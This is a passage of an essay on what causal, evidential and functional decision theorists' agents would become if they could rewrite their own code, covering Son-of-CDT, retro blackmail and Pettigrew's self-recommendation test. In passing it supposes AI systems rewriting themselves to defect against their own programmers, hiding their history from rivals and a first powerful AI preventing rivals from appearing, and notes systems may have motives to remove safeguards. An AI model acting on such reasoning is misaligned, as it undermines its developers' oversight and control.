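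The agent's choice of successor causes what the predictor finds in the 8:00 scan. One-boxing is worth 990,000 dollars and two-boxing 11,000, as in EDT's calculation for the original problem. CDT therefore favours one-boxing here.

Nothing the agent writes at 7:00 can change what the other predictor saw in her 6:00 scan. Let q be the agent's credence, for the causal calculation, that this scan leads her to put the million in the box. A one-boxing successor is worth q × 1,000,000, and a two-boxing successor is worth 1,000 more, whatever q is. The agent can write any program, so it can write one that treats the two problems differently.

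| What the successor does | CDT's value at 7:00 | EDT's value at 7:00 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes one box in both problems | 990,000 + q × 1,000,000 | 1,980,000 |
| Takes one box after the 8:00 scan, both after the 6:00 scan | 991,000 + q × 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes after the 8:00 scan, one after the 6:00 scan | 11,000 + q × 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes in both problems | 12,000 + q × 1,000,000 | 22,000 |

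The agent installs the program in the second row, which is a simple case of Son-of-CDT, the decision procedure a CDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself freely. By EDT's calculation, the agent gives up 979,000 dollars through its choice about the 6:00 scan. The agent can know this. Once it has worked out which program it will write, it will expect the 6:00 predictor to have foreseen it, so q will fall to about 0.01. Two-boxing after the 6:00 scan will still look better to the agent by 1,000 dollars.

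The agent doesn't need to know in advance which problems its successor will meet. Arbital describes Son-of-CDT as a rule that follows logical decision theory, the family to which FDT belongs, for correlations formed after 7:00, and CDT for correlations formed before. In a prisoner's dilemma, Son-of-CDT cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7:00 and defects against one made earlier, even though the earlier clone rewrites itself in exactly the same way when it gets the chance.

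The time on the clock is shorthand for whether the rewrite causally affects the other party's information or choice. If the 6:00 predictor waits until 9:00 to fill her boxes but still relies on her old scan, the delay changes nothing. Similarly, if an agent in a distant galaxy will choose next year, but no signal from the rewrite can reach it by then, Son-of-CDT treats that choice as fixed.

The result also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. If it had gained access to its code at 5:00, it would have written a successor that takes only one box from each predictor. So two CDT agents with the same goals and beliefs can end up with different rules because one got access to its code two hours earlier.

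According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents that Son-of-CDT creates will treat the same original moment as special. At noon, a plain CDT agent would want a successor that counts correlations from noon onwards. Son-of-CDT still evaluates programs by what installing them at 7:00 would have caused, so it has no reason to move the line. CDT is not self-recommending, since it ranks another procedure above itself, but Son-of-CDT can be. (Whether this discredits CDT is a separate question.)

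### Why the rewrite does not lead to FDT

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that a CDT agent would not arrive at a satisfactory decision procedure if its designers left the choice of decision theory to it. They accept that an AI system would have reason to find and correct systematic failures in its own choices, and that how to decide is itself a decision problem.

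They begin with a case where self-modification works. Someone is about to copy a CDT agent, and the agent will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent keeps CDT, it and its copy will both defect and get 1 each. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change and they will get 2 each. CDT favours the rewrite because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate.

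Now suppose that the agent misses this opportunity and gets another one after the copying:

1. At t = 1, the agent can rewrite itself.
2. At t = 2, someone copies it.
3. At t = 3, the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. At t = 4, they play.

At t = 3, neither agent can influence the other. If p is the probability that the other will cooperate, a program that cooperates is worth 2p and a program that defects is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Each agent therefore leaves itself as it is, defects, and gets 1. CDT's calculation leaves out the fact that the agents run the same code on the same information, so if either had rewritten itself to cooperate, the other would have done the same.

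The agent has the same preferences at t = 1 and t = 3, and it maximises expected utility at both times. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that these facts don't determine what the agent is aiming at. They use "optimization target" to mean an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's target changes over time because, at each moment, the agent holds fixed everything that its choice at that moment does not cause. At t = 1 the agent can foresee this change, and it will give something up to prevent it.

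In their general description, a CDT agent at time t would rewrite itself to choose, from then on, whatever would have been best according to a causal calculation made at t. The new procedure does well in every problem like Newcomb's that begins after t but still does badly in those that began before.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the earlier problems matter even though the agent will leave them behind, because anyone who has its original source code can create a new problem of the same kind at any time. They illustrate this with the retro blackmail problem.

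An AI system has grown rich trading stocks, and a researcher has a copy of its original code. He can deploy a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He is honest and good at predicting how AI systems behave. He is also risk-averse, so he will deploy the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides. Both know all of this.

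Soares and Fallenstein think the system should clearly use the opportunity to make itself refuse. The researcher could work out from the original code that it would do so, and he would not deploy the virus. But a CDT agent will regard his model of it as something it cannot affect. The system's losses then look like this:

| What the researcher's model of the system does | System remains free to pay | System commits to refusing |
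| --- | --- | --- |
| Ends up paying | $100 million | $150 million |
| Commits to refusing | Nothing | Nothing |

The agent declines to commit because remaining free to pay is never worse and may save $50 million. If it is certain that the model also declines, it would pay as much as $49 million to stop someone else from installing the commitment. If the model is accurate, however, only two of the four outcomes can occur: the agent remains free to pay and loses $100 million, or it commits to refusing and loses nothing.

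Rewriting itself before the researcher gets the code would not help if he gets the original version. The agent reasons the same way from its creation onwards, because none of its choices affects what its original code would do. If he were going to get the rewritten code instead, a CDT agent would commit to refusing.

Making CDT updateless also isn't enough. Soares and Fallenstein find that an updateless version of CDT refuses to pay an ordinary blackmailer but still pays in the retro blackmail problem, where even the agent's policy has no effect on the researcher's model. To refuse there, an agent has to treat its own choice and the model's choice as outputs of the same procedure, as FDT does.

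Soares and Fallenstein judge the CDT agent's successor unsatisfactory by comparing its losses with what it would lose if its choice and the model's choice changed together. A CDT agent rejects that comparison, so the judgement is open to the circularity objection. Their prediction of what the agent would become avoids the objection because it follows from CDT's own formula. A committed two-boxer can agree that a CDT agent would not turn itself into an FDT agent, and think the agent is right not to.

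Soares and Fallenstein also consider having the system work out which decision theory humans would have wanted given more time to think, instead of relying on its own judgement. The designers would still have to trust the system's existing procedure to make that decision well, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt we understand decision theory well enough even for this.

### Could a CDT agent adopt a logical theory after all?

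Some people doubt that a CDT agent would write the exception for earlier correlations. In a forum discussion of Son-of-CDT, one participant imagined a CDT agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and can hand control either to Son-of-CDT or to a successor that follows a logical theory without exceptions. The logical successor would get more resources from predictors who had studied the original agent, and could use those resources to make more paperclips. The participant inferred that the CDT agent would choose the logical successor, since a CDT agent with this goal chooses whatever causes the most paperclips.

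Another participant replied that this relies on a sense of "causes" that CDT does not use. Agents that install the logical successor tend to find fuller boxes, but installing it does not cause the boxes to be fuller. The objector then explained that they had assumed the predictor would revise her forecast when the new agent took over. If a CDT agent expects this, it has no reason to write the exception, because every forecast that matters will be an effect of the rewrite. But the objector acknowledged that this is a feature of a particular problem, not of CDT.

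Even where the exception applies, it may be worth very little. In the earlier example, an agent using CDT values it at 1,000 dollars. If the agent thought it had only a one in a thousand chance of meeting a predictor who relied on an old scan, the exception would be worth 1 dollar in expectation. We have assumed so far that programs cost nothing to write, but if including the exception cost more than 1 dollar, or made a serious error slightly more likely, the agent would prefer to leave it out.

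What a CDT agent would adopt also depends on its options. In another exchange, one person saw no motive for the exception, and the other insisted that it earned an extra thousand dollars. They eventually traced part of their disagreement to whether the original program can dictate how its successor handles particular problems. If it can't, and must choose between plain CDT and plain FDT, then in the example with two scans FDT is worth 990,000 + q × 1,000,000 dollars to the agent and CDT is worth 12,000 + q × 1,000,000. A CDT agent would then adopt FDT, because it would gain 979,000 dollars from the later predictor and give up only 1,000 with the earlier one.

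Finally, the agent may expect others to respond to which decision theory it follows. If it thought someone would soon pay a fortune to every follower of alphabetical decision theory, it might install that theory. Arbital's description of Son-of-CDT therefore holds only if others respond to what the successor does or would do, as in a fair problem.

### What an EDT agent would change

An EDT agent would take one box from both predictors in the earlier example without rewriting itself. It counts its choice of a successor at 7:00 as evidence about both the 6:00 and 8:00 scans, so it has no reason to treat the two predictors differently. But it does have reasons to bind itself before certain evidence arrives.

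Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who takes advantage of this. A trading system assigns a 0.4 per cent probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in, and the scandal would cost the system $150 million. The blackmailer, an honest researcher, finds out whether the scandal is real and perfectly predicts whether the system would pay him $100 million if he asked. He sends a letter asking for the money only if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The letter explains all this.

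Once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is conclusive evidence that there is one. An EDT agent prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays, even though paying can't prevent a scandal.

Before any letter arrives, the same EDT agent would rather be one that refuses. If its policy is to pay, it has a 99.6 per cent chance of losing $100 million to the researcher and a 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million in the scandal, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. If its policy is to refuse, it has only the 0.4 per cent chance of losing $150 million, for an expected loss of $0.6 million. Its choice of policy at this point is not evidence about the scandal, so it would rewrite itself to refuse. After the letter arrives, making the same rewrite would be evidence of a scandal, so the agent would not make it. A CDT agent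 would refuse to pay at either time without a rewrite.

Sometimes CDT and EDT agents would both want to bind themselves. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicted that it would have paid on tails. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both agents refuse when she asks, but would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. With a reliable predictor, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars before the toss. *Two Types of Updatelessness* includes the argument that ordinary expected utility is enough to make an agent accept a rewrite today that will make it pay tomorrow.

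An agent can't list every such case in advance. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes a single "meta-commitment" that covers them all. The agent resolves to act in any future problem as it would now want to commit to acting if it already knew about the problem. An EDT agent that makes this commitment becomes "Son of EDT".

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether an EDT agent could get itself to take one box when both are transparent. The agent would have to understand the problem and have a chance to commit before it saw what was in the boxes. The author tried adding a stage where the agent puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it takes one box, but had trouble making this work.

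The escrow should work if the predictor takes it into account. Suppose she is 99 per cent accurate, and an uncommitted EDT agent will take both boxes whatever it sees. An agent that has not yet looked then expects 990,000 dollars if it commits and 11,000 if it doesn't. If it has already seen a full box, committing gains it nothing and costs it a thousand dollars.

When a CDT agent rewrites itself, it therefore holds fixed whatever the rewrite does not cause, while an EDT agent holds fixed only what it already knows and anything else that its choice of rewrite is not evidence about.

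### What an FDT agent would change

An FDT agent has less reason to bind itself. It already selects policies and counts the effects of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. In the two-scan example, it would take one box from both predictors and gain nothing by writing a commitment to do so. Arbital presents this as an advantage of logical decision theories in general, because agents that follow them don't have to use up resources to control their later selves.

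Soares and Fallenstein apply updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT, to retro blackmail. In one version, the agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and searches for a proof that one of its policies leads to the best outcome. If it finds none, it moves on to the next outcome. Here the outcomes are losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million. The agent can prove that a policy of refusing to pay leads to no loss, because the researcher's model of it would also refuse. It can't prove this for a policy of paying, because he blackmails those who pay. The agent therefore refuses, even if it never gets a chance to rewrite itself after he obtains its code.

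This version of UDT relies on an unlimited ability to determine which proofs exist, and it may fail when chance affects the outcome, because there may be nothing to prove. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy, not as a program anyone could run.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies when an agent's properties persist through self-modification, which he calls "tiling". His concern is safety, since a safeguard is of little use if the system has a motive to remove it. He sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT. These results give some formal support to the idea that updateless agents would keep their decision theory. But FDT still lacks a complete formal statement, so nobody can yet prove in general what an FDT agent would install.

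An FDT agent would also abandon FDT in some circumstances. In an example from Arbital, a being called Omicron hits CDT agents on the head with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. If Omicron instead hit FDT agents, but spared any who had rewritten themselves in time, an FDT agent would have good reason to switch to another decision theory. The claim that FDT recommends itself is more plausible for fair problems.

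Two agents that both choose updatelessly may still disagree. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* discusses how far back such an agent should go in honouring commitments it would have made. Its author talked to many updateless decision theorists for a week and found no agreement on this. On the strongest view, the agent should go back as far as possible, even to before its own creation. An agent that goes back only to last Tuesday starts from different beliefs, so it may prefer different policies and may see no reason to adopt the earlier date.

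### Different starting theories, different endpoints

Suppose a CDT agent, an EDT agent and an FDT agent have the same goals and the same beliefs about the world, and that all three gain control of their own code at 7:00. Applying each theory to the choice of a successor gives these results:

| Situation after 7:00 | Successor of the CDT agent | Successor of the EDT agent | FDT agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
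| Newcomb's problem, scan at 8:00 | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6:00, boxes not yet seen | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Transparent boxes, scan at 6:00, agent saw the million before 7:00 | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy made at 6:00 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Retro blackmail, original code taken at 6:00 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
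| Smoking lesion that also influences what agents install | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |

In the retro blackmail row, the EDT agent does not yet know at 7:00 whether the researcher will deploy the virus. Committing to refuse is evidence that the researcher's model of the agent does the same, so EDT favours the commitment. In the last row, the lesion makes agents more likely to write a successor that smokes, so for an EDT agent, writing one would be unwelcome evidence that it has the lesion. The other two agents ignore the correlation because neither the rewrite nor the procedure behind it affects who has the lesion.

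Each agent has improved its procedure as far as it can by its own standard, and no two of them agree in every row. Sharing all their evidence wouldn't remove the differences, because they already agree about how often predictors are right and how much money is in the boxes.

All three agents agree in the first row, and they would agree much more often if they could rewrite their code early enough. Suppose they do so before anyone has studied or copied them and before they receive any relevant evidence, and that later predictors examine the rewritten code. Each would then install a successor that takes one box, pays the driver who rescues it from the desert, and refuses to pay blackmailers. They would also agree on the many everyday problems where nobody predicts them and nothing else correlates with their choices.

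These conditions may be hard for an AI system to meet, because its developers had its code before it could modify itself. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent could face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90 per cent accuracy. Suppose the programmers cooperate if they predict that the agent will cooperate, and otherwise defect. With the payoffs given earlier, an EDT or FDT agent would value cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If the programmers base their prediction on the original code, Son-of-CDT will defect.

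Other agents could also exploit Son-of-CDT's origins. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. According to Arbital, an agent that follows a logical theory should get $9 from a CDT agent in either role if each knows the other's code. Participants in a discussion of Son-of-CDT disagreed about whether a CDT agent could solve this problem by rewriting itself. One argued that the rival could already have decided to reject any share below $9 from whatever a CDT agent builds, and that Son-of-CDT would treat that policy as fixed and give in. Another replied that the rival would have to know Son-of-CDT's history, which Son-of-CDT might be able to hide. A third argued that if the CDT agent were the first very powerful AI system, it could prevent serious rivals from ever appearing.

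Hiding its history would not make Son-of-CDT agree with the successors of EDT and FDT agents about agents it can never affect. The Evidentialist's Wager depends on very large numbers of distant agents who reason as ours does. Those successors can take into account the correlations between their own choices and the distant agents' choices, and if they want to save lives everywhere, these correlations may outweigh everything nearby. Son-of-CDT ignores the correlations however early the CDT agent writes it, because a rewrite here has no causal effect on what the distant agents do.

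## Whether a theory may recommend its own replacement

A CDT agent that gains control of its own code will replace CDT with another procedure. Some people conclude that CDT must be the wrong theory, since even its followers would abandon it. Many causal decision theorists accept that the agent would make the change but still endorse CDT. This is consistent if CDT is an evaluative standard, because an agent can replace its decision procedure and still keep the standard it used to judge the replacement.

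### One standard, applied to different acts

As a standard, CDT is the claim that a choice is rational when no alternative would cause a better outcome in expectation. As a procedure, it involves working out the causal expected value of each option and taking the highest. An agent could meet the standard without running the procedure, for example by following a habit that happens to favour the same acts. It could also run the procedure and do badly by the standard if running it had bad effects.

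This situation is familiar from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Someone who recalculated the effects on welfare before keeping each promise would be hard to trust, and might produce less welfare than someone who kept promises out of habit. A utilitarian can recommend the habit and still hold that producing the most welfare is what makes an act right.

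The CDT agent in the earlier example installs a one-boxing procedure at 7:00 because a predictor will scan it at 8:00. If it then faces the boxes at 9:00, the causal standard implies that installing the procedure was rational but that taking one box is a mistake that costs the agent 1,000 dollars. These verdicts concern different acts at different times, so it is consistent to say that the agent acted rationally at 7:00 by ensuring that it would act irrationally at 9:00.

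### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit defended this kind of position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, a robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open a safe full of gold, threatening to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. Opening the safe would probably not save them, because the robber would not want to leave witnesses. The police are fifteen minutes away. The man takes a drug that makes him severely irrational for a short time. When the robber threatens the children, the man says he loves them and asks the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out and does better to escape.

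Parfit thinks any plausible theory of rationality would approve of taking the drug. It doesn't follow that it is rational to ask a robber to shoot one's children. The man had a good reason to put himself in a state in which he would act for bad ones. (An FDT agent might take the drug too, if the robber could not otherwise tell that threats would fail.)

Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should make themselves believe some other theory. He imagines a universe ruled by Satan, who cannot change which theory of rationality is best. But Satan knows which one it is, and he makes believing it turn out badly by that theory's own measure. The best theory would then imply that people should stop believing it, even though it would still be the best theory. Satan could do this to any theory, including FDT. More generally, it can be rational to become almost anything if somebody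 powerful enough rewards it. If a billionaire paid people to believe that seven is even, acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false.

These cases show that a correct theory could recommend its own abandonment in some possible situation, but not that it could do so in Newcomb's problem. Satan responds to what people believe about rationality, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes they will take. People who think that self-effacement counts against CDT can therefore accept everything Parfit says about Satan and limit their objection to fair problems.

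### Whether the right theory would endorse its own use

Yudkowsky and Soares make roughly this complaint. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and point out that CDT does not. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory endorses. On their view, CDT deserves praise for "its ability to recognize its own flaws" but is a weak candidate for the true theory.

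The choice of word does not settle much, because a causal decision theorist could let Yudkowsky and Soares use "rational" for procedures and use another word for the property that taking both boxes has at 9:00. But they also have two substantive arguments.

One argument is that if it is rational to commit oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had made the commitment. An agent that does so gets the same benefits without the trouble and expense of binding itself, which is a practical advantage. But a two-boxer will say that only a commitment made before the prediction can cause the million to be in the box.

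The other argument is about what we would want for people we love. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone can agree that it would be great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. If some other theory were correct, parents would have reason to hide decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children learned the truth and did worse. Parfit's distinction makes sense of this odd result. A parent may hope that a child is more confident before an exam than the evidence warrants, because confidence helps, even though it doesn't change the evidence. Likewise, a causal decision theorist can want her daughter to be a one-boxer before any predictor meets her.

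Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that decision theorists have long accepted that it is sometimes better to be irrational. For example, someone who would ruin himself to expose a blackmailer is a poor target, so he is better off than someone who would sensibly pay. But Schwarz thinks a person who is already being blackmailed, and who can escape ruin by paying a single dollar once, should obviously pay, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

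Schwarz treats the question of what to build as a separate one. An engineer who wants an agent to maximise its lifetime utility should consider how others will respond to the agent's dispositions, and might well avoid building a purely selfish CDT agent. But the engineer can get the same behaviour by changing the agent's goals rather than its decision theory. In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin goes to prison for one year if both stay silent and for five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. Suppose instead that she minds her twin's years in prison as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, they serve a total of 2 years if she also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent with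 these goals stays silent. A vengeful streak would similarly make a CDT agent refuse to pay blackmailers.

For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. An agent choosing its own successor is less free than an engineer to change the goals. A selfish CDT agent would give its successor unselfish goals only if it expected the later cooperation to benefit its present selfish goals more than the successor's generosity would harm them. Keeping the old goals and installing a better decision procedure would avoid that loss.

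*On Functional Decision Theory* also includes a case where the engineer would do better not to give the agent FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", the man would probably never have existed, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends having children. An engineer designing only the man, not his father, could take the man's existence for granted and spare him the misery by giving him CDT, which recommends not having children.

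### The missing premise

*I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (Shlegeris, 2019) is a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, a reader sympathetic to CDT and a defender of FDT argued at length over whether CDT's failure to endorse itself refutes it. The CDT sympathiser thought that academic philosophers usually mean a standard by "decision theory", while AI safety researchers usually mean a procedure. He knew of nobody who accepted CDT as a standard and also wanted to build AI systems that always act as CDT recommends.

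The causal standard recommends Son-of-CDT, which does not behave like FDT towards predictors who scanned the agent before the rewrite. So the dispute can't be resolved by treating CDT as the true standard and FDT as the best procedure. The defender of FDT also said that he and his colleagues cared mainly about the standard. FDT, as he understood it, concerns which choices an agent makes and leaves open how the agent reaches them.

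The CDT sympathiser then set out what an argument against the causal standard would need:

1. Agents who run CDT as a procedure get less over their lives than agents who run certain other procedures.
2. Agents should run whichever procedure gets them the most.
3. So agents should not run CDT.
4. If agents should not run a procedure, the corresponding standard is false.
5. So the causal standard is false.

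He could accept the first three steps (though "gets them the most" might mean different things to CDT and EDT agents). The fourth step rules out self-effacing standards, and he saw no reason beyond intuition to believe it. He added that philosophers usually treat self-effacement as a fairly weak objection to a moral theory.

The defender of FDT replied that he did not need the fourth step, because Son-of-CDT gets less utility than FDT. But FDT gets more utility only if we count gains that installing it does not cause, so the circularity objection applies to this reply too.

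The FDT defender's other argument is harder to dismiss. Part of CDT's appeal is that it never tells an agent to do something that will definitely make things worse, such as leaving 1,000 dollars on the table. But Son-of-CDT will leave the thousand behind in a transparent box if the scan came after the rewrite. Someone who accepts Son-of-CDT has given up this part of CDT's appeal, and still does worse than an FDT agent when the scan came first. He asked why such a person would not switch to FDT.

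The CDT sympathiser answered with a version of a case MacAskill used against FDT. A predictor who errs once in a trillion times puts a million dollars in a transparent box if she predicts that you will open it, and a bomb if she predicts that you won't. You see a bomb. Opening the box would kill you, and you would lose nothing by leaving it closed. The sympathiser found it deeply irrational to open the box, but quite reasonable to take a pill beforehand that would make you someone who opens it whatever is inside. If the alternative is to get nothing, the pill is a good bet for anyone who values their life at less than about a billion billion dollars. Intuitively, he objects to *acts* that definitely make things worse, but not to committing oneself to a policy that will occasionally require such an act.

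Another reader doubted that the intuition is so precise. "A rational person would not do what definitely makes things worse" sounds about as plausible as "it is not rational to do what definitely makes things worse", but only the second is clearly about acts rather than policies. If people endorse both before they have thought about predictors, the intuition should not count fully in favor of the causal standard. This weakens the case for CDT somewhat but does not help FDT much, since FDT conflicts with both versions.

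Even if the two sides never agree about the standard, they may agree about many of the systems they would build. The CDT sympathiser thought that building AI systems that take one box is better by both standards. He also noticed that the causal standard can have different implications for a designer and for the agent she designs. Suppose a designer is building twin AI systems that will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, and she wants both to do well. Her choice of program causes what both twins do, so by the causal standard she should make them cooperate. But if one of the twins already exists and can rewrite only itself, then by the same standard it should install a program that defects. So "the procedure that CDT recommends" is incomplete unless we specify who is choosing and what they can affect.

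### Self-recommendation as a formal test

In a 1971 paper, David Lewis considered a similar question about inductive methods, the rules for forming beliefs from evidence. We can use an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of different methods, including itself. Lewis called a method "immodest" if by its own estimate no rival was more accurate, and argued that nobody could fully trust a method that wasn't immodest. Such a method would be like a consumer magazine that advised its readers to buy a different one. Brian Skyrms applied the idea to decision theories in 1982, and Christopher Meacham used it in his 2010 paper proposing cohesive decision theory.

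The comparison with belief may be misleading. If an inductive method yields the estimate that it is inaccurate, we have a reason to doubt all its results, including that estimate. When a CDT agent works out that another procedure would earn more, it learns that a predictor will treat it better if it stops acting on CDT's ranking of acts, but it finds no error in the ranking itself.

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) develops self-recommendation into a general test and claims that a theory that fails it cannot be correct. He arrives at the test by criticising a more familiar kind of argument. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Suppose a maximin agent can have 1 unit of utility for sure, or 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. It takes the 1, then gets a second choice between 1 for sure and 3 if it does *not* rain and 0 otherwise, and takes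 the 1 again. It ends up with 2, but the two gambles together would have given it 3 whatever the weather.

Pettigrew thinks this bad result proves little against maximin, because a tool that works poorly in one situation may make up for it in others. Deciding whether it does means weighing its results across situations, and weighing results under uncertainty is what decision theories are for. He argues that we can avoid begging the question against maximin only by using maximin to weigh them.

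Pettigrew also has a more direct argument. Suppose a theory is correct about which options are permissible, and it implies that using it is impermissible. It could hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct, so the theory cannot be correct. Pettigrew sets aside theories too complicated to apply by assuming that the agent always succeeds in picking an option the theory permits.

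Even under that assumption, using a correct theory could leave an agent worse off. In Parfit's story, the robber can exploit the man because the man responds rationally to threats. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer thinks that CDT's verdicts are correct and that using CDT will cost her a million dollars, because the predictor will foresee that she uses it. Pettigrew's argument works best when a theory affects its user only through the choices she makes with it, and those choices do not affect which options she is offered. His calculations assume these conditions. They use a version of expected utility theory in which the state of the world is independent of the act, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions for future work.

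### Which rules pass

In Pettigrew's main set-up, an agent knows that it will face a choice between two options, that the world may be in either of two states, and that every payoff lies between 0 and 1. It does not know the exact payoffs, but it must decide now which theory it will use to choose. A theory's value in each possible case is the payoff of the option it would recommend.

Expected utility theory does not recommend its own replacement, because in every problem the agent might face, it picks the option with the highest expected utility by the agent's own probabilities. No rival can do better in any of these problems, so none can do better on average, however likely each problem is.

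Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory often fails to recommend itself. It lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes by applying a risk function to probabilities. If the function squares them, a fair coin toss for 3 units of utility or nothing is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent prefers 1 unit for sure, although the toss has an expected utility of 1.5.

An agent with such a rule can prefer a rival rule. Suppose another fair coin will first determine whether the agent gets 3 units or must choose between the sure unit and the toss. If it keeps its rule, it will get at least 1 unit and has a half chance of 2 more, which it values at 1 + 0.5² × 2 = 1.5. If it switches to ordinary expected utility theory, it will take the toss, so it has a three-quarters chance of 3 units overall, which it values at 0.75² × 3, or about 1.69. It would therefore rather switch.

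Pettigrew raised probabilities to various powers from 0.5 (which favours risk) to 2 (which avoids it), and every power he tested failed except 1, which is expected utility theory. In his main calculations, agents at both extremes preferred less extreme versions of their rule. We would expect something like this if decision theories were like capabilities, with agents that start from different rules all seeing a move towards the same rule as an improvement. But when an agent using the squaring rule knew that it would be offered a bet at an uncertain price, it preferred a slightly *more* cautious rule for some distributions of the price. Pettigrew also hasn't proved that every non-neutral risk function fails.

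He gets similar results for agents with imprecise credences. Such an agent might think only that the chance of illness is between 10 and 30 per cent. Under Γ-maximin, the agent compares the lowest expected utility each option has across the range and chooses the option for which it is highest. Under maximality, the agent rejects an option only if some alternative has higher expected utility at every point in the range. Both rules fail his test for some ranges. Among the rules he tests, the only one that always passes is to choose as though one's credence were the middle of the range, here 20 per cent. Few supporters of imprecise credences like that rule, since it makes the imprecision irrelevant to choice.

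The last group of rules is for deep uncertainty, where the agent cannot assign probabilities at all.

| Rule | How it ranks options | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | By the worst case | Passes |
| Maximax | By the best case | Passes |
| Hurwicz criterion | By a weighted average of the best and worst cases | Passes |

Maximin passes because the agent might face a problem in which both options yield 0. Every theory therefore has the same worst case, and maximin ranks no rival above itself. Maximax passes because both options might yield 1, which gives every theory the same best case. The Hurwicz criterion combines the worst and best cases, so it also ranks all theories equally.

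### What passing and failing show

These ties show that passing the test cannot make a theory correct. Suppose an agent can have 0.5 for sure, or a gamble that pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Maximin requires the sure payoff and maximax requires the gamble, so they cannot both be right, yet both pass. The test also gives a maximin agent no reason to keep maximin, because maximin ranks maximax, and even a rule that always takes the worse option, as equally good.

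Pettigrew agrees that passing is not sufficient, and mentions a theory that permits every option and therefore permits itself. He also shows that maximin still passes when amended to reject any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Maximax also passes with the same amendment, but the two amended rules still disagree about the gamble.

A strict rule can also recommend itself for silly reasons. Alphabetical decision theory recommends the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, so it recommends itself over causal, evidential and functional decision theory. If its inventor had called it "the zebra rule", it would have recommended causal decision theory.

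More serious rivals can also endorse themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is, as far as they know, stable under reflection in fair problems. An FDT agent that received a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT even briefly, because it reasons that if its procedure led it to pay, it would receive more such letters. But Son-of-CDT can also recommend itself, so an agent that kept any theory that endorsed itself would keep whichever of the two it started with.

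Whether passing is necessary depends on what the theory is for. If it is a procedure for an agent that can easily rewrite itself, failing is a serious defect, because the agent will replace the procedure as soon as it notices. A designer who wants to predict the agent's long-run behaviour then has to study the successor. If the theory is a standard, failing refutes it only given a further premise, such as the ban on self-effacing standards that the CDT sympathiser rejected.

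That premise is more plausible for some failures than for others. A CDT agent can blame the predictor, who pays people for being disposed to do what CDT counts as a mistake. An agent that squares its probabilities cannot blame a predictor in the two-coin example, because nothing there responds to its theory or its choice. Its defender could still say that the agent's risks change once the first coin lands, and that each evaluation is right when the agent makes it. Burgess and Joyce defend CDT by accepting the same kind of inconsistency over time.

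A philosopher who has trained herself to take one box can still believe that two-boxing is rational, and say so as she leaves the thousand dollars behind. An artificial agent that has installed Son-of-CDT could also still believe that the causal standard is correct. But if its new code doesn't use that belief to make choices, the belief won't affect what the agent does, including whether it rewrites itself again.

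## Whether the argument for preserving goals also preserves decision theories

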